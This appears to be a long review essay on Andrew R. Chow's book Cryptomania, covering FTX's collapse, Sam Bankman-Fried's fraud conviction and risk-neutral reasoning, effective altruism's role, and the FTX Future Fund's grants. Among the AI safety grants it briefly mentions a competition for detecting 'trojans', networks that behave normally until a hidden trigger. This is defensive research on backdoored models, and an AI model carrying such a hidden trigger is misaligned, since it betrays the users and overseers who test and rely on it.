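# Andrew R. Chow's "Cryptomania" on FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

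## The book and the events it describes

*Cryptomania*, by Andrew R. Chow, is a work of journalism about the cryptocurrency boom of the pandemic years and the crash that ended it in 2022. Chow is a correspondent for TIME magazine, and this is his first book. Simon Element, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published the hardcover on 6 August 2024, and the paperback followed on 1 July 2025. The main figure is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Before his fall, Bankman-Fried was one of the most famous supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

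Chow covers technology, culture and business for TIME. Simon & Schuster's *Andrew R Chow*, his author page, lists four TIME cover stories, including one on the race between AI companies and a profile of the programmer Vitalik Buterin that came out a few months before the crash. He previously wrote for The New York Times, Pitchfork and NBC News. He found his subject in 2020 on Clubhouse, a live audio conversation app, where the amount of talk about cryptocurrencies amazed him, according to The Gist's *The Rise And Fall Of Crypto*, a podcast episode with him as a guest. So he came to crypto through its enthusiasts more than its finances, which probably helps explain why artists take up so much of a book about an exchange.

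### From a lunch at MIT to a prison sentence

In 2012, while a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Bankman-Fried met the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill had helped lay out the philosophical framework of effective altruism, sat on the boards of many of its institutions, and once called Bankman-Fried a "collaborator" (New Statesman, 2023). The London Review of Books, in *Going Infinite*, dates the movement's beginning to the founding in 2009 of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to commit money to charity.

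According to the Princeton Political Review's *What Sam Bankman-Fried Never Understood*, MacAskill pitched Bankman-Fried over lunch on earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Prospect magazine illustrates the argument with a doctor who might save a hundred lives by working in a poor country, whereas somebody who becomes rich enough to pay for a hundred such doctors could save 10,000. Bankman-Fried took up the idea and kept promoting it once he was rich. In the week after FTX failed, Hoffower (2022) still introduced him in Fortune as a strong proponent of it.

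Earning to give does not specify where the money should go. MacAskill's answer, as Quartz summarises it, is that it should help people who are not yet born as well as those alive now. This idea underlies longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even slightly reducing the chance of losing that future might do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. Longtermists therefore focus especially on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many consider AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, a top priority. Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for projects of this kind.

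Bankman-Fried's money came from trading. After MIT, he joined Jane Street, a Wall Street firm where interns bet against one another, sometimes with weighted coins, to learn to put numbers on uncertain outcomes. He was very good at it. In 2017 he left to start a trading firm, Alameda Research, and recruited young traders who were also effective altruists.

Prospect's review of Michael Lewis's biography of Bankman-Fried describes an early quarrel at Alameda that gives a fair idea of how he reasoned. About $4 million in cryptocurrency had gone missing, and his managers wanted to stop trading until they knew whether somebody had stolen it. Bankman-Fried put the chance of its turning up at 80 per cent and proposed to carry on as if the firm still had 80 per cent of it, or $3.2 million. That is close to risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble only by its average outcome, however large the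 possible loss. His colleagues replied that if the money never came back, investors would not accept an average as an explanation and would accuse them of fraud. They tried to force him out, failed, and left. The money did turn up, and according to Prospect, nothing could shake his trust in his own judgement after that.

Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019. It was a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that holds customers' money and coins and lets the customers trade with one another. FTX offered futures, which are contracts on a coin's price at a later date, and Bankman-Fried wanted established financial institutions to feel comfortable using it. Within about two years investors valued it at more than $30 billion. He moved it to the Bahamas. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*, reported that his own fortune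 had been estimated at up to $24 billion in 2022 and that nearly all of it had vanished.

FTX collapsed over about ten days in November 2022. A leak revealed that a large share of Alameda's assets was tokens that FTX had issued. Such tokens keep their price only while people trust the issuer, so the news damaged both companies. Traders rushed to sell the token, and customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX did not have. The run exposed a shortfall that Bitcoin Magazine put at $8 billion, and FTX filed for bankruptcy.

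### How customers' deposits reached Alameda

FTX had falsely assured customers that it kept their deposits safe and separate from its own assets, that it did not use them, and that Alameda got no special treatment. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, Bankman-Fried had his associates alter FTX's computer code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts of cryptocurrency from the exchange. He also made false statements to financial institutions to hide what he was doing with customers' dollar deposits. Alameda then spent the money on investments, property, political donations and repaying its own lenders.

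In a video for Dailymotion, Chow also explained FTX's "risk engine", a set of automatic tools that closed out any trader whose bets had become too dangerous to other traders. Alameda was exempt, though it was the biggest and riskiest trader on the exchange. Chow added that the insurance fund Bankman-Fried had described to Congress, which was supposed to absorb customers' losses, did not exist, and that a random bit of code had generated the figure given for it.

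Three of Bankman-Fried's deputies pleaded guilty and testified against him: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda; Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX; and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Ellison told the jury that he had instructed her to use customer deposits to repay Alameda's lenders. On 2 November 2023 the jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors said he stole over $8 billion from customers and took another $1.7 billion from investors in FTX and $1.3 billion from lenders to Alameda. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years, half what the prosecution asked for, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024) noted. Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion.

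Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. His factual claim has some support. The newsletter writer Molly White points out that one of those investments, a stake in the AI company Anthropic, rose so much after the bankruptcy that it substantially helped to repay FTX's customers. But the appeals court held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, in the same week that he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

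The ruling affects how to read any book about Bankman-Fried, including Chow's. The verdict does not depend on whether he meant to give the money away or sincerely thought he could replace it. Those questions are about his character and perhaps about effective altruism.

### How Chow builds the book

*Cryptomania* has a prologue, an introduction and four parts: "The Idealists", "The Kingpin", "The Power Struggle" and "The Fall". Protos' *Book Review* counts 40 chapters, which average under eight pages each in the 320-page hardcover. Chow uses these short chapters to move between Bankman-Fried and a cast of people who mostly never met him. In chapter 18, he criticises news organisations for not asking basic questions about FTX during its rise. The book ends with an epilogue named after Zuzalu, a gathering linked to Buterin, followed by a glossary and notes. The publisher describes the period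 covered as the "tumultuous twenty months" leading to the industry's downfall. If the downfall is FTX's bankruptcy, that period began around March 2021. The narrative then continues to Bankman-Fried's conviction.

The idealists of the first part are largely people who made or bought NFTs. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique record on a blockchain, usually sold as ownership of a digital image or item. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, so that no single bank or company controls it. In Chow's account, many newcomers entered crypto through NFTs. The outline of his interview with the magazine Skeptic, *Andrew Chow — Cryptomania*, describes NFTs as helping to fuel the boom and then becoming one of its victims. Artists who sell NFTs are typically paid in cryptocurrency, which they have to keep somewhere, and some of the people Chow follows kept theirs on FTX.

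The book contrasts Buterin with Bankman-Fried. Buterin created Ethereum, the blockchain on which much of the NFT trade took place, and he wants to spread financial power widely, whereas Bankman-Fried concentrated it. Publishers Weekly's *Cryptomania* (2024) calls him the "anti-SBF" and mentions that he negotiated a smaller share of the business for himself. Chow also praises Buterin in a list of recommended reading, describing him as perhaps the most important thinker in crypto and a man who wants to repair many unjust structures besides the financial ones.

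This contrast is about who controls the coins as well as about temperament. Someone who holds coins directly on a blockchain controls them with a private key, a secret code needed to spend them. Someone who leaves coins with an exchange has only the company's promise to return them. Exchanges are far easier to use, which is why they attract beginners, but the theft at FTX was possible only because customers had handed over control. Chow makes this point about Bankman-Fried's expansion in Africa. In a passage quoted in Blockworks' *'Cryptomania' reveals the true cost of SBF's charitable facade*, he writes that Bankman-Fried was "happy to take shortcuts in terms of security and centralization" if more people bought in as a result. The design argument holds up well, but it does not by itself show that those newcomers would have fared well with decentralised crypto, since an NFT can lose all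 its value even in its owner's own wallet.

Chow relies on documents that emerged after FTX collapsed and on his own interviews with former FTX staff, such as the analyst Christine Chew, and with artists and small traders, such as the Nigerian artist Owo Anietie. An extract in Fortune, *Behind the scenes of how 'effective altruism' went to die* (Chow, 2024), is a good example of this method. It includes the recollections of Chew, an unnamed staff member, and Natalie Tien, who ran public relations at FTX and was also Bankman-Fried's assistant. Chow also uses an email, found by FTX's bankruptcy team, in which Bankman-Fried's father complains about his salary. For the deceptions themselves, he relies on what came out at the trial.

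The court record is about as solid as evidence on a fraud gets, because the witnesses testified under oath, the defence could cross-examine them, and an appeals court has since reviewed the result. The interviews are the better source for what working at FTX felt like and what people there believed, but they are the memories of a few people, who will tend to remember the warning signs now that their employer has gone to prison.

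### Hidden borrowing and the comparison with 2008

Chow attributes the 2022 crash to hidden, interconnected chains of borrowing, much like those behind the 2008 financial crisis. In that crisis, banks had repackaged risky mortgage loans into derivatives, securities whose value depends on something else, and sold them. When homeowners stopped paying, institutions that had never lent to them lost money. According to the Skeptic outline, the chain in crypto ran through hedge funds, exchanges and lenders, all playing "dangerous money games" in the belief that the market might keep growing forever.

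Such a chain can break when token prices fall. A fund that has borrowed against its tokens no longer has enough security to cover the loan, so the lender demands repayment. The fund sells tokens to raise the money, which pushes the price down further and puts the next borrower in the same position. If the firms have kept their debts to one another secret, outsiders can't tell which will fail next, so lenders call in loans from sound and unsound borrowers alike.

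Ellison's testimony fits this picture, since Alameda was one of the borrowers and its lenders wanted repayment. The comparison with 2008 explains why Alameda was desperate for cash, but not why the cash came from FTX's customers. An exchange that had kept deposits separate could have repaid every customer even with Alameda bankrupt. Prosecutors also date the scheme from 2019, well before the boom peaked. Publishers Weekly reads Chow as blaming the collapse on a "Jenga tower of insanely risky financial instruments" that Bankman-Fried engineered, whereas the interview outline spreads the blame across the whole industry. The two accounts are compatible if the borrowing determined when FTX fell and the fraud was the reason its customers bore the losses.

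The parallel with 2008 is uncomfortable for crypto's idealists too. Crypto was supposed to get rid of predatory middlemen, but on Chow's account it produced new ones, with less oversight and many of the same painful fees.

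## Effective altruism inside FTX, as Chow tells it

Chow shows effective altruism at FTX through Christine Chew, a financial analyst who moved to the Bahamas in 2021, at 25, to join the company. She thought cryptocurrency could help people without access to banks in countries like Turkey and Argentina. She also believed in effective altruism and saw Bankman-Fried as someone doing good on a very large scale.

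### Life at the Albany

FTX first put Chew up in a four-star hotel. A few months later she moved into a $6.75 million apartment at the Albany, a resort with a golf course, private restaurants and a marina for very large yachts. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive who often threw parties there, officially owned the apartment, but Chow treats it as one more company property. FTX paid restaurants to stay open around the clock and let employees expense cars, including BMWs. It also chartered planes to bring employees' Amazon parcels from the mainland.

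Bankman-Fried's penthouse in the same resort cost $30 million and had a spa, a pool and Italian marble floors. Nishad Singh called it "super ostentatious" and wanted to find somewhere cheaper. Bankman-Fried told him that he would pay $100 million to end the drama of house hunting, so Singh gave up and moved in.

Chew excused the spending by assuming that FTX was making so much money that the perks came to perhaps 0.1 per cent of a day's earnings. She was speaking loosely, and the figure can't be right for the housing, because $30 million is 0.1 per cent of $30 billion, roughly what investors thought the whole company was worth. The bigger problem is that she compared the perks with earnings at all. A company can reasonably do that, but an effective altruist should ask what else the money could do, and the money spent on a penthouse could have done the same amount of good elsewhere however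 rich the buyer is.

The residents were duller than their later reputation suggested. Chew remembers people discussing philosophy and effective altruism in a hot tub, and very boring evenings talking about board games and maths. After the crash, many outsiders believed that the residents were all polyamorous and dating one another. Chow attributes this belief to a misreading of an online article and to some old blog posts by Caroline Ellison.

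The work wore Chew down. Many employees worked twelve hours a day or more, seven days a week, and lived and socialised with their colleagues. FTX had no HR department and no real job titles, so people fought over territory and for the favour of Bankman-Fried, whom Chew calls "the monarch and the dictator". He had put his own psychiatrist, George Lerner, on the payroll. When Chew told Lerner that she felt lonely and lacked a purpose, he answered that everyone at FTX felt lonely. FTX fired her in April 2022, after about eight months.

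Chow dates Chew's first dinner at the penthouse to December 2022. This must be a mistake, because by then FTX was bankrupt and Chew had been gone for most of a year. He probably meant December 2021, which falls in the middle of her stay.

Chew was fired, so she isn't a neutral witness, but she doesn't sound vengeful. She defends her former colleagues against the wilder rumours, and she left still believing in Bankman-Fried's vision, though she knew the company was badly run.

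### Investing now to give later

Chew wasn't donating any of her salary. According to Chow, many effective altruists at FTX, including Bankman-Fried, no longer thought it rational to donate from each pay cheque. They thought it more effective to invest their earnings and give far more later.

There is a serious argument for investing money before giving it away, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that savings grow by 20 per cent a year. A donor with $1,000 can give it now, wait a year and give $1,200, or wait ten years and give nearly $6,200. If a dollar does as much good in ten years as it does today, waiting does much more good. But each year there is some chance, *p*, that the investment collapses or the donor loses interest and keeps the money. The expected gift after one year is then $1,200 × (1 − *p*), which is less than $1,000 if *p* exceeds one sixth, or about 17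 per cent. Even if *p* is only 10 per cent, so that a ten-year wait slightly more than doubles the expected gift, the chance that anyone receives anything is only about 35 per cent.

In November 2021, one person who later commented under MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) had recorded a forecast that FTX customers faced a 10 per cent yearly risk of losing their funds, and lowered it to 5 per cent the following March. The commenter had hacks and bad investments in mind, not fraud. For a donor who kept savings on FTX, a 10 per cent risk of loss and a yearly chance of about 7 per cent of never following through would together bring *p* to about 17 per cent, where waiting is no longer worthwhile. MacAskill had met a number of wealthy people who talked about giving and then didn't do it, which he called "by far the normal human behavior" in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective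 Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. A donor therefore didn't need to be very pessimistic, or to suspect a crime, to put *p* above 17 per cent.

Chow's own objection is about motive. Chew eventually realised that her and her colleagues' actions looked "identical to those of any money-obsessed trader with no higher purpose". Chow is right that until the day of the gift, the patient donor and the greedy trader do the same things. So nobody, possibly including the altruists at FTX themselves, could tell from their conduct whether they were greedy. A donor can avoid this problem by putting money irrevocably into a charitable fund and investing it there, which is compatible with the argument for waiting.

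Bankman-Fried faced the same doubt in public. In February 2022 he gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that MacAskill co-founded to advise people on careers that do good. It was published that April as *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022). The host, Rob Wiblin, asked what might persuade people who doubted that he would give his fortune away. Bankman-Fried said he had given between $50 million and $100 million so far and suggested checking again in a year. If the number hadn't grown, he said, that would be a bad sign. His foundation did make grants that year through the FTX Future Fund, but by February 2023, a year after the interview, he was awaiting trial over the source of his money.

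### Three steps forward, half a step back

Over dinner at the penthouse, Bankman-Fried talked endlessly about effective altruism and risk. Chew recalls that Bankman-Fried thought people were too risk averse and should prefer choices that might take them "three steps forward or half a step back".

Taken literally, this advice is quite cautious. A bet that wins three steps or loses half a step breaks even with only a one-in-seven chance of winning, and a loss is small enough that the player can try again. Hardly anybody would refuse it at even odds. But the bet is cautious largely because the possible loss is small, and the risk neutrality that Bankman-Fried defended elsewhere puts no limit on the loss.

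Bankman-Fried argued for that view in the 80,000 Hours interview. Someone with $10 billion would be mad to stake it on a coin toss for another $10 billion, because the extra money would add little to their life. For a donor, though, the second $10 billion can do about as much good as the first. He guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before risking running out of good uses for it. When Wiblin suggested that an altruist might sensibly gamble $10 billion for an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing, Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He had reasoned the same way about founding FTX. He gave it a 20 per cent chance of any success, which made him the most optimistic person at the company, and went ahead because the possible payoff was so large that even a 20 per cent chance of it was worth a lot.

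This is a reasonable argument for a small donor, whose losses other donors can make up. It gets weaker as the donor gets bigger, and Wiblin had introduced Bankman-Fried as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. If a donor that large loses everything, many other people's plans fail too. (Wiblin later published clarifications of his views on diminishing returns and risk aversion.) The argument also applies only to a donor's own money, and FTX's customers had never agreed to be risk neutral with theirs.

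In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried accepted the label of a Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He said he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen tested this view by asking whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised some caveats, such as whether a second Earth would really double the value if people might have colonised it anyway, but he then took the hypothetical as given and never refused to play.

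Each round multiplies the average outcome by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 per cent. But the player keeps something only by winning all ten, and the chance of that is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. In the other 839 cases nothing is left, but the average still rises because ten wins produce 1,024 Earths.

Cowen asked whether this didn't just "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". The St. Petersburg paradox is about a coin game in which the prize doubles with every head until the first tail. The average prize is infinite, although most players win very little. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". That's true for any fixed number of rounds. However, a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, since each round looks as good as the last, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything,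 which is a worthless outcome even by the risk-neutral standard.

A podcast hypothetical is weak evidence of how someone runs a company, and Bankman-Fried could have picked up his taste for huge risks outside effective altruism. Skeptic's outline of its interview with Chow traces that obsession to Bankman-Fried's time at Jane Street. It also treats his decision to go to trial instead of taking a deal as another gamble.

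### What the charity did for the business

Chow also argues that Bankman-Fried's philanthropic image helped FTX grow, and Africa is his main example. In a passage that Blockworks quotes, he writes that investing there let Bankman-Fried play "both selfless philanthropist and digital colonizer". Bankman-Fried felt he could do a lot of good cheaply while profiting from young people who were desperate to escape poverty and authoritarian rule. FTX did market itself in Africa. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, it held a series of smart events in South Africa, Nigeria and Ghana in the months before its bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried tweeted "Hello, West Africa!" days before the collapse.

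The book's central African figure is the Nigerian artist Owo Anietie. He left agency work in 2021 to make NFTs full-time and that September launched AfroDroids, a collection of profile pictures that The Guardian Nigeria called the biggest of its kind out of Africa. He told Steffi O., in *He Donated $500K+ Worth of ETH*, that he then gave more than $500,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to build a free art and dance academy in Nigeria. The comparison is awkward for the altruists at the Albany, who were still waiting for their savings to grow.

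Chow cites an estimate that half the participants in Africa's NFT community left after FTX crashed, but they didn't necessarily leave because of the crash. His own earlier reporting gives a reason for doubt. In TIME's *The FTX Crash Will Have a Lasting Impact*, published twelve days after the bankruptcy filing, he interviewed Liam Vries, a Zimbabwean artist who had opened an FTX account that summer. American friends had recommended the exchange, and he had seen its aggressive advertising. Vries lost access to about $2,260 in ether. He told Chow that he had put his money on FTX partly because he was selling less art, so for him the slump had come before the crash. His case supports Chow's more basic claim, that FTX's advertising drew in people who couldn't afford to lose their savings.

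Chow extends the colonial comparison to the Bahamas, writing that Bankman-Fried, like earlier colonisers, settled in the Caribbean and meant to remake the country "in his own image". The concrete evidence that Blockworks quotes is about disputes over whether Bahamian employees matched the work ethic of their international colleagues. Chow links these disputes to Nassau's history of racial segregation. The international staff worked such long hours that failing to match them was hardly a fault, but a dispute about working hours can't support the whole comparison with colonial rule. The African material is stronger because FTX was taking deposits there from the people it claimed to help.

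In a video he recorded when the book came out, Chow said that in late 2021 Bankman-Fried set up a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and a nonprofit, both ostensibly to guard against pandemics. Behind the scenes, according to Chow, Bankman-Fried was funding many politicians he thought might help with crypto-friendly regulation. He gave to Democrats openly and to Republicans in secret, and most of the money came from FTX customers' deposits. By Chow's count, 196 members of Congress received some of this money.

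Bankman-Fried described the pandemic work differently at the time. He told Cowen that he was funding an organisation called Guarding Against Pandemics, volunteered that his brother was heavily involved in it, and argued that the next disease could easily be deadlier than COVID. That is a good cause, and lobbying for it would also require friends in both parties. But he told 80,000 Hours that he was spending more than half his time on crypto regulation, going to Washington every couple of weeks, and trying to stop the subject from becoming partisan. Secret gifts to Republicans fit that aim well but do nothing for a public image, so on this point Chow's evidence supports the claim that Bankman-Fried bought influence better than the claim that he bought a reputation.

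### What MacAskill and 80,000 Hours have said

MacAskill and 80,000 Hours have both discussed Bankman-Fried's sincerity and the movement's share of the blame. Their statements described here all predate Chow's book, so they aren't responses to it.

MacAskill is almost certain that Bankman-Fried sincerely believed in effective altruism. They met when Bankman-Fried was about 20 and the movement barely had a name, so faking it would have been "the most wild long con ever", MacAskill told Clearer Thinking. He accepts that power may have corrupted Bankman-Fried later, so that other motives took over while he still thought he was serving a good cause. This is compatible with Chow's account of Chew, who drifted a long way from her purpose without ever lying about it.

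Chow's and MacAskill's accounts differ on why the group chose the penthouse. Singh told MacAskill that it was more luxurious than they wanted, but that the Bahamas had few mid-range properties and the company needed a secure place where many employees could live together. MacAskill found this believable because the offices were cramped huts in a parking lot and he never saw anyone on a yacht. He also points out that Bankman-Fried let journalists see the penthouse. In Chow's version, Singh wanted to keep looking but Bankman-Fried couldn't be bothered, which suggests that the choice had more to do with impatience than a shortage of properties. MacAskill has since noticed that Bankman-Fried admitted to 80,000 Hours that he liked nice apartments, and he concedes that Singh's story may not have been entirely accurate.

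MacAskill had worried that the trial might turn up a spreadsheet weighing the fraud's costs and benefits, but he came to think that nobody had made such a calculation. He relies on *Why They Do It*, in which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argues that white-collar criminals seldom weigh up their crimes and more often slide into them without thinking, with nobody to check them. He also argues that the fraud was a terrible bet on utilitarian grounds. That point is weaker, because an overconfident person could have done the calculation and still made a terrible bet. MacAskill does leave room for less direct influences, such as a habit of paying too little attention to what could go wrong, or moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something bad.

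80,000 Hours sees a closer link. In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (November 2022), it acknowledged that it had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give and had held him up as a good example, and it began removing the praise from its website. Six months later, 80,000 Hours (2023) called it plausible that his "unusual willingness to fully embrace naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. Naive maximising means pursuing one measure of the good while ignoring other moral rules. The organisation made him a negative example in its advice on earning to give and toned down its language about doing the *most* good. It also told readers to limit the downsides before seeking upsides, which is more or less what he had recommended to Chew at dinner.

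MacAskill (2022) first responded just after the bankruptcy filing, in *A personal statement on FTX*. He wrote that if the people involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He also wrote that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that he was ashamed if this goodwill had "laundered fraud". MacAskill thus conceded a good part of what Chow argues about the uses of a charitable image.

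Some members of the movement think he should concede more. A commenter under his 2024 post argued that effective altruism had supplied FTX with people, resources and a style of reasoning about consequences, and so couldn't present itself purely as a victim. (The journalist David Morris goes further and, as Lawfare summarises him, traces the fraud mainly to a hubris that the movement instilled.)

People who left Alameda in 2018 had warned MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was reckless and always wanted to double down. MacAskill says the warnings didn't alarm him in 2022 because several of these people had since changed their minds, and some were taking Future Fund grants or trading on FTX. Another commenter dismissed this evidence as meaningless, since people had a financial reason to stay close to FTX. That objection is strong for those who took grants but much weaker for those who kept a large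 part of their own savings on the exchange, because they stood to lose it.

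## The FTX Future Fund's grants for AI safety and existential risk

Neither Chow's extract in Fortune nor the reviews of *Cryptomania* by Protos, Blockworks and RealClearMarkets (2024) mention the FTX Future Fund or AI. Information about the grants therefore has to come from other sources, chiefly the fund itself.

The fund opened at the end of February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. Its staff published one detailed account of their work, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), at the start of July. They described their main aim for the year as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". The grants were partly an experiment in how to give away very large sums.

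Nick Beckstead, who led the team, had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, an older and larger funder of similar causes. His co-authors were Leopold Aschenbrenner (the "leopold" of the byline), Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill. Hoffower called MacAskill an unpaid adviser to the fund, while Lawfare counts him among its leaders. Both descriptions seem fair, since he took no salary but put his name to the fund's public report and later resigned with the staff.

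### How the fund chose its grants

The fund's favourite method was regranting, which means giving chosen people budgets from which to recommend grants. A hundred well-connected people might know many promising students and researchers whom a small staff doesn't. After a pilot with 20 people, the fund signed up more than 100 regrantors in April and gave each between $100,000 and a few million dollars to direct, with most budgets towards the lower end. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

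A regrantor who found somebody worth supporting sent the staff a recommendation, which they approved unless they saw a problem. They checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. The speed sometimes mattered, as it did for Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley who had to decide on an offer from a law firm. After a regrantor came across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and Leach went to work on biosecurity instead.

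The danger is that a harmful project needs only one regrantor to recommend it. If such a project looked good to just 2 per cent of regrantors, and its founder could approach 100 of them, the chance that at least one would recommend it would be 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent, assuming they judged independently. The fund kept its regrantors' names private, which made it harder to approach many of them. Ryan Carey defended the secrecy on roughly these grounds in a comment under the update. Another commenter thought that publicity would also harm a regrantor's social life, because every new acquaintance might be after money, but he admitted that secrecy risked nepotism and too little accountability.

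The other safeguard was the staff's own screening. Beckstead and colleagues reported that it had caught a few harmful or inappropriate proposals. They also paid regrantors according to the volume of their grants as well as the quality, which is an odd incentive because regrantors were also supposed to reject proposals. It doesn't seem to have caused a rush of grants, since more than half of the regrantors had made none by June.

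The fund's open call began on 28 February and gave anyone three weeks to apply. It drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69 of them, or 4 per cent. First reviewers gave each application a score out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of those, which made up around 61 of the 69 successful applications. Applications that scored four or five had about a 1 per cent chance. The staff nonetheless spent a lot of time arguing over borderline cases, and they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour of work.

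The Future Fund team had hoped the call would attract technology founders from outside effective altruism. Mostly it didn't, and the applications they liked tended to come from people already in the movement or working on the same problems. One commenter objected that three weeks is hardly enough for an outsider with a full-time job to work out a fundable idea. This is a good objection, and it makes the result weak evidence about whether such founders exist.

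The staff made the remaining grants, funding projects they already knew about and thought were good. They didn't consider this much of an experiment. They expected other donors to fund most of the best projects anyway, and thought their experience had confirmed this.

### Where the money went

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Artificial intelligence received 76 of them, more than any other field, but only $20 million (15 per cent of the money). Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million (23 per cent) through 30 grants, and effective altruism received $34 million (26 per cent) through 61.

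| Channel | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| All channels | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The fund rounded its figures, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

Despite the fund's interest in new funding models, its staff directly chose the grants for 55 per cent of the money. Their priorities differed from the regrantors': about 35 per cent of the regranted money went to AI, compared with only 7 per cent of what the staff gave directly. The staff also gave $24 million of the $34 million for effective altruism. This fits poorly with their wish, stated in the same document, that members of the movement would propose work that was "less meta and more object-level", meaning more work on the problems themselves and less on the movement.

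Most of the AI grants were small. Only 11 regrants across all fields reached $500,000, so at least 49 of the 60 AI regrants were below that. One $5 million regrant made up nearly half the AI regrant money, and the other 59 totaled roughly $6 million, or about $100,000 each on average. The fund made over 20 grants of between $3,000 and $20,000 to university students for summer projects, primarily in AI safety.

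That $5 million went to Ought, an organisation building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. The argument for counting this as AI safety is that people who judge only a machine's final answer may approve one that is wrong in a way they can't detect. If the system works through steps that a person can follow, they can check the process too, and perhaps keep checking it as the tasks get harder. It's a reasonable research bet, but a better research assistant is useful to everybody, including people who want to build more powerful AI quickly. The benefit to safety therefore depends on whether the method spreads, not just on whether the product works.

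Other grants were closer to what most people would call safety research:

- Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for himself, his students and his collaborators to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. This came through the open call, and the staff singled it out as a project they might not otherwise have considered.
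- The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students for nine weeks. With every place filled, that is $4,900 a student.
- A competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, received $50,000 in prizes for detecting "trojans". A network with a trojan behaves normally until it meets some hidden trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.
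- Gabriel Recchia at the University of Cambridge received $380,000 to train versions of GPT-3, a language model, to find flaws in the arguments of other models, and then to test whether this helped people who weren't experts to judge those arguments.

The fund also paid up to $250,000 for a new round of a 2016 survey that had asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people, and $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to do three months of safety research. The AI money went to salaries, prizes, teaching and a little computing, which probably explains why the field had the most grants but only the third-largest total. Biorisk spending included a $10 million investment in HelixNano for early trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which was more than any item on the AI list.

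It is harder to say whether the grants did any good. Beckstead and colleagues were pleased with regranting but mostly thought it was too early to tell. They said they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by dollar value, even without deferring to the regrantor. That shows that the staff and the regrantors mostly agreed, but not that either group was right. A commenter, Parker Whitfill, suggested a better test. The fund had partly randomised who took part in regranting, and after a few years it could also have compared the projects it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, but it didn't last that long.

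### The later total and MacAskill's organisations

The total had risen to about $160 million by September, the figure that Lawfare gives for the year. Most of the increase was probably already planned, since the staff had reported in June that they were likely to make another $25 million of grants soon. The $160 million is the amount promised, some of it in instalments over several years. In October the FTX Foundation put its own giving at $140 million, with only $90 million through the Future Fund. The fund's figure is most likely below $160 million because much of the promised money had not yet been paid. After the collapse, Gamboa (2022) reported $190 million from the foundation and related nonprofits, which includes giving outside the fund.

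According to one reader's summary on Goodreads, Chow treats Bankman-Fried's actual giving as tiny beside his wealth. $190 million is indeed only about 0.8 per cent of his estimated $24 billion. This isn't a decisive criticism of his generosity, because he openly planned to give most of his money later and the fund was only months old. More seriously, much of the $24 billion didn't exist in any form he could have given away.

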